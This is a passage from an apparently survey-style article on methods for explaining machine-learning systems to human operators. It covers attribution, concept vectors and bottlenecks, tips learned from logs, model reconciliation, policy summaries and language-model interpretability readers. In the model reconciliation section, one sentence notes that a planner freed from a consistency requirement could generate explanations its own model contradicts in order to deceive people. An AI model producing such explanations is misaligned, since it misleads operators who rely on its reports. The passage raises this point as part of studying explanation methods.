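This is a worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the direction of an input's effect, or whether the input had much effect at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope at the example itself, sometimes did much better on tables of data. Every method was close to chance on images, but the researchers scored individual pixels, while a doctor looks at whole patches, so the image results are weaker evidence about heat maps.

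One approach is to decide what the user needs to know and test it directly by running the model many times with altered inputs. For a model with ten inputs whose output changes no faster than they do, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the machine completes them before sending the message, which can still be as short as "without this patch, grade 3".

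Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader conclusion for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what its output already reveals. If the model could be any smooth function, its slope at one point is uninformative, because the function can bend arbitrarily sharply just beyond that point. The slope becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on how steep and how curved the function is. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such facts with the explanation. In the aircraft example, the message could add "this holds unless B's speed changes by more than 10 knots."

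*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on different ones. A faithful ranking would have to differ between those models, so it would not be stable. This matters less to an operator who needs an explanation of the model now running than to a regulator who wants the same reasons after every retraining.

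Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the choice of reference input, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. The checklist is reasonable for a research paper, but a doctor could not use it in a minute.

### Finding a direction for a concept

A doctor reading a scan thinks about lesions rather than pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test an already trained network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses.

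1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs with new vessels, and examples without it.
2. Run the network on both sets and save the activations from one layer.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For a new photograph with activation *a*, calculate how fast the grade 4 score *h* would change if the activation moved along that direction: *S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.
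5. Repeat this for many photographs of the same grade. The share with a positive *S* is the concept's score for that grade.

Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random comparison sets, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. Storås and Sundgaard used 45 photographs showing each abnormality and 20 comparison sets. They found that new vessels were the most important concept for grade 4, as the medical guidelines would suggest.

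For the doctor's photograph, the message might be "more new-vessel signal would raise the grade 4 score". This is easy to misread, because a positive *S* describes how the network would respond to more of the concept. *S* can be positive even for an eye with no new vessels.

The technique can still expose a mistake in the model as a whole. In an earlier network for the same disease, Kim and colleagues found that a type of aneurysm associated with grade 2 had a high score for grade 1. The network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor they consulted wanted to tell it to give that sign less weight, but the developers would have to make that change.

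The scores also depend on which examples the researchers draw. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5, meaning no consistent effect, in the next. They prove that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and confirm this on images, tables and text. The variance of the final score does not necessarily fall in the same way, as *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes.

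This happens because the score depends only on the sign of *S* for each photograph. Suppose that *S* is clearly positive for 40 photographs out of 100, clearly negative for 20 and almost zero for the other 40. A tiny shift in the direction could make *S* positive for all 40 borderline photographs at once and raise the score from 0.4 to 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau's remedy is to divide the random examples among several runs and average the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

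Averaging removes the noise from random comparison examples, but it cannot correct a poor choice of examples for the concept itself. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that different collections of examples for the same concept can give quite different directions, and that a direction can mix the concept with related ones. If most photographs of new vessels came from one clinic's camera, the "new vessels" direction could partly represent that camera, and the same error would appear in every run.

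### Deciding from named concepts alone

Both techniques so far describe a network after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) instead changes the network so that it first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. In one test on knee x-rays, the network estimated ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and used them to grade arthritis.

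Storås and Sundgaard built a bottleneck with the six retinal abnormalities. One network predicted which were present, and a second step chose the grade by computing a weighted sum of the six scores for each grade. The model gave the doctor's photograph grade 3 because the network had missed the new vessels, an error visible in the list of concepts. When the researchers corrected that one entry, the grade changed to 4.

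This is the most useful of the three messages because the doctor can check the fact it gives against the photograph and change the result by correcting that fact.

The weakness is that each concept prediction is a number, which can carry information beyond the concept itself. For instance, the network might score bleeding at 0.97 in one kind of eye and 0.91 in another. The doctor would read "bleeding: present" both times, but the second step could learn to treat the two scores differently. The decision would then depend partly on the kind of eye, which the message doesn't mention.

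Training can weaken the link between a concept's score and its name. When designers train the concept and answer steps together, they minimise the error in the final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ, which it set to 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for photographs of birds. A small λ adds little penalty for concept scores that don't match their names. In the bird data, every training image of a species also carried the same list of concepts. A network could therefore do well by recognising the species and outputting its list, even if the list included a red wing that the photograph does not show.

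The retinal experiment contains a possible sign of hidden information in the concept scores. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong concepts throughout the test set, overall accuracy fell from 55% to 54%, although average accuracy across the five grades rose from 56% to 59%. The corrections must therefore have spoiled at least as many grades as they fixed. This could have happened because the wrong scores carried useful information, or because the researchers used crude replacement values, taking extreme scores from the training data to stand for "present" and "absent". Accuracy rose to 65% when they corrected only the photographs that the system had graded wrongly, but a doctor would not know in advance which those were.

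One way to limit the extra information is to round every concept score to yes or no before the second step, so that six scores can sort photographs into at most 64 groups. But rounding also discards legitimate detail, because the severity of retinopathy depends on the amount of damage as well as its type.

Bottlenecks also need training images that experts have labelled with every concept. Only one of Storås and Sundgaard's datasets, with 1,842 photographs, had labels for all six abnormalities as well as the grade. They trained the ordinary network on more than 33,800 photographs, and it reached 67% on the test set, compared with 55% for the bottleneck. They concluded that concept activation vectors are the better compromise until larger labelled datasets exist.

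### A shared layer of symbols

All three techniques depend on someone choosing the right inputs or concepts beforehand. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose a permanent layer of human concepts between a system and its users, which can grow as they work together. The system may compute in any way, but it should explain itself and take advice in symbols that people already understand. Their main reason is that exchanging raw images or recordings of behaviour would place an intolerable load on people, and concepts that a system develops for its own efficiency are unlikely to match human ones.

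To build this layer, designers collect concepts from users, experts or documents, and train a classifier to recognise each one. When a user asks why the system chose one plan over another, the system samples many situations and fits a simplified model of its own choices in terms of those concepts. In the aircraft example, a controller might ask "why not send A down?" and get the answer "descending is a worse option when the levels below are busy". An early version by the same group also gave an uncertainty estimate for each part of the simplified model, because the classifiers make mistakes and the sample may be too small.

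Under the proposal, a system that cannot find any explanation in the concepts it has should treat its vocabulary as incomplete and ask the user for more concepts. It can highlight the relevant part of the situation, for example with a heat map, to show where a concept is needed. If the user has no suitable concept either, as could happen with a system that outperforms people, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system teach one, using methods from tutoring software.

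Detecting a missing concept is hard. The early version reported one when its search for an explanation failed, but a search can also succeed with the wrong concept. If the unnamed mixture of speeds, climb rates and spacing often occurs in busy traffic, "the levels below are busy" may fit well enough for the search to stop there. Kambhampati and colleagues see a similar danger when a system interprets a person's demonstrations, and recommend that it always treat its conclusions as somewhat uncertain. The system could attach the same uncertainty to an explanation, provided it has measured how often that explanation fails.

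### What people do with these explanations

DARPA's teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, 10,800 of whom worked through the experiments unsupervised. Turek's summary reports that people preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The summary gives no figures for these conclusions. It credits them to a May 2019 report, halfway through the programme, so they may rest on far fewer than 12,700 people.

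That last conclusion would be very good news for operators if it holds generally, but it does not fit well with the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which a fuller explanation hardly changed how often students rejected bad advice. The results may differ because a picture of the wrong object is easier to notice than a missing symbol on a bar chart.

An explanation can fail without the reader noticing, as an experiment by Kim and colleagues shows. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, so that a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to establish which one each network relied on. Finally, they showed heat maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, when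 guessing would give 50%, and people were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Scores from concept activation vectors matched the networks' true behaviour in the same test. But Kim and colleagues checked those scores themselves rather than asking people to use them, so the test does not show that people would decide better with concepts than with heat maps. Storås and Sundgaard compared their explanations only with medical guidelines and left trials with eye specialists as the next step.

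People can also understand a system better without making better decisions. In one DARPA study that Turek describes, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at diagnosing the condition. This could help them spot patterns in the algorithm's answers, but if they cannot tell when an answer is wrong, they have no reason to overrule it.

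Letting people test an explanation may help them more than only showing it to them. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine learning researchers and engineers a tool that listed the internal components behind an image classifier's mistake, each with a short label. They first studied the list, then got controls for turning components up or down. Once they had the controls, all eight began testing their ideas about the cause, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on how plausible the explanation sounded. All eight corrected both of the mistakes they worked on, including some whose cause they had not identified.

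The controls always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. Participants also worried that a correction might have side effects or fail on other images. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, far longer than a doctor or controller has. A developer could still use such a session to prepare the messages operators see later.

### How much of the gap this closes

Human concepts are well suited to retinopathy grading because doctors define the grades by the abnormalities they see. A network that imitates their grading is therefore likely to track something close to those abnormalities. Arthritis grading is similar. When people have defined a task in their own terms, a fixed vocabulary can cover much of the information the system needs, and a bottleneck can even let an operator find and correct the system's mistakes.

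The aircraft network is a harder case because it gained its advantage from a variable that controllers have no word for, a mixture of speeds, climb rates and spacings. Attribution would divide the mixture's effect among those quantities. Because the scores have to add up to the whole output, nothing would be left over to show that a variable was missing. A concept activation vector for "busy traffic" might get a high score because busy traffic and the mixture often occur together. A controller who was given that explanation but saw light traffic would have a sensible reason to reject good advice.

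A bottleneck limited to the controllers' concepts would either lose the mixture, and some good advice with it, or encode the mixture in the score for "busy traffic". The first outcome could give designers some idea of the size of the gap. They would train one network with the bottleneck and one without it on the same data, round the concept scores so that they could carry little extra information, and compare the quality of the advice. A large difference would show that the vocabulary was missing something useful, but not what. Storås and Sundgaard's figures cannot be used for this because their ordinary network was trained on much more data.

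## Messages about where the operator and the machine differ

An operator with a sensible plan does not need to hear most of what a machine has learned. Several research groups have therefore built methods that compare the machine with the operator and report only a difference between them. These messages omit almost all of the learned world model, so they are useful only if the method picks the difference that matters.

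### Choosing a single tip

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, look for the one rule that would most help people in jobs where each decision affects the next. Their tips have the form "if ψ(*s*), take action *a*", where *s* is the current situation and ψ is a condition that is either true or false of it. Someone who follows a tip ρ takes action *a* whenever the condition holds and otherwise carries on as before. If π<sub>H</sub> is the person's own policy, π<sub>H</sub> ⊕ ρ is that policy with the tip added, and *J* is the total reward a policy earns on average, the best tip is

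ρ* = arg max<sub>ρ</sub> *J*(π<sub>H</sub> ⊕ ρ).

The human policy appears in the formula, so a true and important rule scores nothing if people already follow it.

Trying out every candidate tip on people would cost too much, so Bastani and colleagues estimate the reward from logs of past decisions. Let *Q**(*s*, *a*) be the total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and let *V**(*s*) be that total for the best available action. The difference between them is the price of one mistake. By a known result, the reward that a policy π loses compared with the optimal policy π* is the sum of these prices over the situations that π leads to:

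*J*(π*) − *J*(π) = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*V**(*s<sub>t</sub>*) − *Q**(*s<sub>t</sub>*, π(*s<sub>t</sub>*)))].

The gain from a tip is the loss without it minus the loss with it. Logs reveal the first loss but not the second, because people who follow a tip may meet different situations later on. Bastani and colleagues assume that this change is small and use the logged situations for both losses. *V** then cancels, and the estimated gain is the average over the logged games of

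Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*Q**(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a*′<sub>*t*</sub>) − *Q**(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)],

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is what the person did and *a*′<sub>*t*</sub> is what they would have done with the tip. To compute it, Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to do the task well and a second model to estimate *Q** for that network's policy. A program then scored every candidate tip.

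They report that the mix of situations did not shift much in practice. But they say one rival tip failed because people who follow a tip reach unfamiliar situations, where they must also learn to act well. The approximation ignores this effect.

A simpler method would pick the action that the optimal policy takes often and people do not, but this ignores how much time each disagreement loses. Suppose that people differ from the machine in 100 logged situations, losing 0.1 minutes each time, and in five others, losing 4 minutes each time. Counting disagreements would favour a tip about the first group, which could save 10 minutes in total, over a tip about the second, which could save 20.

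### The virtual kitchen

Bastani and colleagues tested their tips in a game where the player manages a kitchen and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player assigns these jobs to virtual workers with different skills. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12, but the server plates one in a single step, while the chef takes 6.

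In the normal setting, people played three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted setting, they played two such rounds and then four without the chef. The best possible score is 20 steps with the chef and 34 without. The data for choosing tips came from logs of 183 players in the normal setting and 172 in the disrupted one. The main experiment randomly assigned 1,317 new players in the normal setting and 1,011 in the disrupted one to see no tip, the algorithm's tip, a tip from the simpler counting method, or the tip that earlier players had recommended most often. In the disrupted setting, the tips appeared only after the chef left.

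The table gives the average number of steps in the final round, taken from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Source of tip | Normal setting | Steps | Disrupted setting | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Counting | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |
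| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |

The article itself gives 22.5 steps for the algorithm's tip in the normal setting, which would make the effect larger. It also describes the earlier players' tips as consistently better than no tip, although their average in the normal setting was slightly worse.

The algorithm's tip beat all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin in both settings. The average saving was modest, at about 0.7 steps in the disrupted setting, or 18% of the gap between untipped players and a perfect score. The algorithm had predicted a saving of 1.8 steps for players who adopted the tip, so incomplete adoption may explain part of the shortfall. The share of perfect final rounds changed more. In the disrupted setting, it was 19% with the algorithm's tip and under 1% in every other group. In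 the normal setting, it was 35% with the tip and 24% to 29% in the other groups.

These results exclude people who dropped out or failed a requirement, such as passing an attention check or finishing a round within 45 steps. They made up about a third of the 2,025 who began the main experiment in the normal setting and about half of the 1,965 who began in the disrupted one. If a confusing tip made some players fail a round, the averages would leave out its worst effects.

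### Following a tip and going beyond it

Players who saw the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" did worse than players who saw no tip, even though the tip is part of the optimal policy. Bastani and colleagues point out that plating comes late in the game, when little remains to change, and that the bottleneck is cooking. Having the server cook twice frees the sous-chef to plate later. Players who saw the tip to have the server cook twice also tended to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, which are parts of the optimal policy that the tip does not mention. Players who saw the other tips did not discover the rest of the policy in this way.

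The four-word message "Server should cook twice" thus helped people find things that it left out, which is evidence that readers can sometimes recover what a short message omits. They had to do so by experiment, and it took them several rounds. The message looked wrong to people who had just learned, with the chef present, never to let the server cook. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef. One player reported ignoring it at first because "it seemed counter intuitive since they're slow", then trying it after running into trouble.

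More players followed the advice to have the server cook once, but a similar share of players who saw no tip did the same. Compliance was high because the advice matched what people would have done anyway, as with the personalised advice in the MAHALO trials.

In a follow-up experiment with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues tried to raise compliance directly. Paying players to follow the algorithm's tip in the first two rounds without the chef raised compliance in the final round by 18%, but saved only 0.4 steps. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. Following the tip was evidently not enough without the other changes that make it effective.

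The kitchen tips are more like training than advice for a single decision, and they would suit an operator who can read and practise beforehand. A controller facing a live conflict cannot replay it four times to see why a tip is good. The game is also deterministic, so it is easier to learn from a few attempts than live traffic would be.

### Correcting the operator's model of the task

A tip states an action but not the reason for it. Model reconciliation gives a reason by correcting what the person believes about the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for planning systems, which choose a sequence of actions using an explicit list of facts and rules.

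The method starts with the machine's model *M*<sub>R</sub>, an estimate *M*<sub>H</sub> of the person's model, and a plan π* that has the lowest cost according to *M*<sub>R</sub>. It searches for the smallest set of changes to *M*<sub>H</sub>, each agreeing with *M*<sub>R</sub>, that produces a corrected model *M̂* in which

*C*(π*, *M̂*) = min<sub>π</sub> *C*(π, *M̂*),

where *C* is the cost of a plan. The person should then see that no other plan is better.

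Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that carries a block to another place. The robot must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. The user knows none of these three facts. If each action counts as 1, the user and the robot compare plans as follows.

1. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a cost of 4.
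2. The user expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down, at a cost of 3, so the tuck looks wasteful.
3. The correction "moving requires a tucked arm" rules out the user's plan. The cheapest remaining plan costs 4, and the robot's plan achieves it.

One of the three facts is enough to make the robot's plan look correct. But suppose the user later learns that the robot must also lower its body to move. A user who doesn't know that tucking does this will expect a separate crouch, and the plan will look faulty again. The shortest message can explain the current decision but leave the user with a model that fails later. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation that no further correction can undo. In this example, it contains two facts: moving requires a lowered body, and tucking lowers it.

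How much this saves depends on the task. In tests on standard planning problems, the researchers simulated the person's model by removing rules at random from a copy of the machine's. In two of the three domains, one to three corrections out of ten were enough to justify a plan. In the third, a delivery problem, four or five out of five were needed. The search for corrections can be slow, because each extra difference doubles the number of possible sets. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours on the researchers' computer, while a controller has six minutes.

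Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in an experimental study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested whether people explain plans in this way. Twenty-two volunteers played a rescue robot and annotated an outdated map to justify its route to a colleague. The 12 who were not asked to be brief mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the minimal set.

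In a second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one and could give up a few points for an explanation. Most who asked for one judged correctly, although the study had no comparison group that decided without explanations. When the route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Under the theory, they should have needed none, but the theory assumes that people can work out the best plan from a correct model, and they often can't.

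The same study measured how much worse the robot's routes become when it avoids explanations by doing what the person expects. The robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the person's map needed no corrections but cost 16, and a compromise with one correction cost 8.5. Advice that needs no explanation may therefore come from a worse plan.

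### Showing the moments that matter

Before relying on a system, an operator may want to know how it behaves in general. A policy summary shows a few short clips of its behaviour, chosen from situations where the choice of action matters most. A widely used method, HIGHLIGHTS, scores each situation by

*I*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*),

the difference in value between the best and worst actions.

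Subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's can favour situations where one action is absurd. Suppose that turning, descending and climbing are worth 10, 9.8 and −90 in one situation, because climbing would cause a collision, and 10, 4 and 3 in another. The first scores 100 and the second 7, though few controllers would need to be shown that a collision is bad. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a milder case in the game Pac-Man, where the highest-scoring situations had the character right next to a piece of food. A later version of the score, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses as its baseline, subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. The two air traffic situations then score 0.2 and 6, so the second ranks higher because its best action is clearly better than either alternative.

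Neither score accounts for what the viewer already knows. *I Don't Think So* comes closer by showing clips from around points where two systems would act differently. If one system were a model of the operator's habits, the clips would show the operator where the machine would depart from those habits.

Viewers of clips also have to find the patterns themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write a summary instead. They recorded 50 episodes of each trained agent in small grid worlds, used fixed rules to describe every observation and action in words, and prompted the language model to identify the main patterns. According to one summary, an agent tended to turn towards the nearest key or door once it had found one. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and were at least as good at identifying the agent from them.

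The language model received only a record of each agent's observations, actions and rewards, so its summary can describe the behaviour correctly without accurately reflecting how the network produced it.

### What would have had to be different

Operators often ask why a system did not do what they expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) answer with a picture of a situation in which the system would have done what they expected. Their agent has a learned world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They train a second network on the same experience to predict the earlier state from an action and the state that followed.

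Suppose the agent took one action and the user wanted another. The forward model predicts the state that the user's action would have produced. The reverse model then generates an earlier state from which the agent would typically have taken the user's action to reach that predicted state. The user compares this generated earlier state with the real one and may be able to change the agent's surroundings, even if they cannot change its policy.

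Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game because someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw four snapshots of each failure, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures. That group was significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong.

The pictures were unusually informative because the researchers deliberately trained the agent in one fixed layout. The reverse model would therefore tend to draw that layout, and the task became close to spotting the difference between two pictures. An agent trained in varied surroundings could have many suitable earlier states, and the one the reverse model drew might differ from the real situation in ways that had no bearing on the agent's choice.

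Pictures are appealing for the concept gap because they don't need names. A display could show the controller the traffic in which the network would have advised a descent, without needing a word for the mixture of speeds, climb rates and spacing. But that picture might differ from the real traffic only by a few knots or a slightly steeper climb, spread across a dozen aircraft. The controller would see that something was different without knowing which differences mattered.

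### What the operator believes

A designer needs some description of the operator to report only where the operator and the machine differ. Tips require the least detailed description, because logs record what people did and the method never has to infer why. But the logs describe a group, so a tip that helps the typical player may contain nothing new for an expert, and a new controller may make mistakes that don't appear in the logs.

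Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the person believes. The 2017 version assumed that the person's model was available in the same formal language as the robot's, but later work relaxes this assumption. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible user models at once. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot proposes an explanation and uses the person's response to refine its estimate. Both approaches are harder to use with short messages, because covering several possible users can take more corrections and a dialogue takes time.

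*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's question to infer where the user and the robot differ. If someone asks a wheelchair-mounted robot arm why it cannot pick up the green cup, the question shows that they expect it to have detected one. A language model searches the robot's records for the cup and reports what is missing. Like the "Why?" button that one controller suggested, this method helps only users who already suspect a problem.

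### A shared vocabulary

All the kitchen tips concerned workers and jobs that players could see on the screen. Bastani and colleagues designed this vocabulary by hand, after pilot studies showed that combinations of tips were too complicated to use. They expect designers to redo this work for each new domain. Model reconciliation likewise compares facts that can be expressed in both the operator's model and the machine's.

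Even a small mismatch can cause trouble. The database in Besch and colleagues' robot listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. In a test on 11 situations, each run three times, explanations of why an action was unavailable were correct 78.8% of the time. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms raised this to 92.4%. A dictionary could fix the problem because the cabinet already had an ordinary English name. It has no entry for the network's unnamed mixture, and a shared layer of symbols would lack one too.

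Live tips partly avoid this problem. In the rule "if ψ(*s*), take action *a*", the machine can check the condition itself and display only the action, so ψ can be a variable that no controller has a word for. For example, "Prefer a turn" would appear whenever the mixture was present. But the controller could no longer tell when the tip should apply, or easily combine it with experience as the kitchen players did.

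### Whose objective counts

Each method also measures differences by the machine's own standard. This was harmless in the kitchen, where the algorithm minimised the number of steps and the players earned bonuses for doing the same. In the earlier example with 1,024 situations, the system's training took no account of overloading a neighbouring sector. A controller who accepted a longer route to protect that sector would appear in the logs to be making a serious mistake, and the highest-scoring tip might be to stop doing so. If two actions differed only in their effect on the neighbouring sector, the system would value them equally, so that difference would add nothing to the situation's importance score.

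Model reconciliation can make the same error with facts. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states that the robot treats its own model as correct, so the search counts anything in the person's model that is missing from the robot's as a candidate for deletion, even if the person is right. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that their explanations match the robot's model only because the method requires them to. Without that requirement, a planner could generate explanations that its own model contradicts and use them to deceive people.

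*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the human and the robot correct each other's models, since neither is likely to start with a complete one. Besch and colleagues built a version of this. If the robot reports that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system overwrites its record. Users can correct facts about the current scene, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or action may still take an expert. The user can make these corrections because they can see the drawer, whereas a controller who cannot see the neighbouring sector has no basis for disputing what the machine reports about it.

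## Turning activations into sentences

Tips, concept scores and corrections to an operator's beliefs all depend on a vocabulary that designers choose in advance. A reader, meaning any method that turns an activation into text, starts instead from the numbers inside the network. Researchers have built most readers for language models, which already turn their internal numbers into words. Early readers produced lists of single words, and the newest write several short paragraphs about one activation.

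### The words an activation points to

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one activation per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's activation *h* by a table *U* with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a fixed function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*U<sub>i</sub>* · *h*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*U<sub>j</sub>* · *h*).

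The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the rows for "rabbit", "habit" and "cheese" are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The scores are 6, 4 and −1, so the lens gives "rabbit" 88%, "habit" 12% and "cheese" almost nothing.

The table *U* suits the last layer, but earlier layers may arrange their information differently, so the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, measures how strongly later parts of the network respond to small changes in an activation, and averages these measurements over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy measurements that spoil the average. Their improved version sorts each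 layer's activations into clusters, makes separate measurements for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, mostly to discard the bad ones. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

A list of tokens is short enough for any operator, but it has no grammar. "Rabbit, habit" could mean that the model has just read about a rabbit, that it is about to write about one, or that it is looking for a rhyme. The list is also limited to tokens. The same method could only rank the five advisories of the collision-avoidance network described earlier, because that network has no other outputs.

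### Features with labels

A network can store more variables than an activation has numbers by letting their directions overlap, as the taxi network did with its intersections. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them again. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = max(0, *W*<sub>1</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>1</sub>),  *ĥ* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>2</sub>.

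Training adjusts the tables and constants to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>*.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry is called a feature, and an activation might be reconstructed as 4.0 times feature 31,207 plus 2.5 times feature 880 plus a few dozen others.

Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its research on how models work internally, lists a first study of a one-layer network in October 2023. By May 2024 the company had extracted many features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of them appeared relevant to safety.

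A feature starts out with a number and no name. A person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and writes a label such as "rhyming verse". Labeling requires human concepts, unlike the search that finds the features. A label can fit the strongest examples but fail on weaker ones. For example, a feature that peaks on poems about rabbits might activate weakly on any small animal, and an operator who saw the label "rabbit poems" would not know this.

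Barez and colleagues list other problems with the method. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and two training runs on the same network can produce different sets of features. A concept that is rare in the training text may get no feature.

Some researchers now doubt that the extra network is necessary. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for overlapping concepts, which came from an older image network called InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

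Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using single neurons from language models directly. They chose each neuron using the passages that activate it most, machine-written descriptions of it, and readouts from the Jacobian lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, each one still needs an accurate label in words.

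### Asking an activation a question

Someone reading labelled features still has to work out what a few dozen phrases mean together. Language models can do some of this work. If researchers insert an activation into a model's prompt in place of a word, the model can sometimes describe the activation without special training. Models do much better after training on examples, and Karvonen and colleagues named the trained models activation oracles.

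To make a training example, researchers need an activation and a question whose answer they already know. They might save an activation from a conversation in which an earlier instruction told the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. They then ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user, and train it to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Researchers first train some oracles on the simpler task of reproducing up to 50 tokens that came just before the activation.

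An oracle suits an operator who knows what to ask. A controller could ask whether the levels below are likely to stay free and get a one-line answer, like the one an interviewed controller wanted from a "Why?" button. But researchers can train the oracle only on facts they already know how to establish, and it has to generalise from those to the questions that matter.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. They also point out that a question gives the oracle a cue. An oracle asked whether a model is treating its user as Russian can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

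### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, designed a reader called a natural language autoencoder, which needs neither questions nor known answers. It relies on the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. The autoencoder has two parts that both start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

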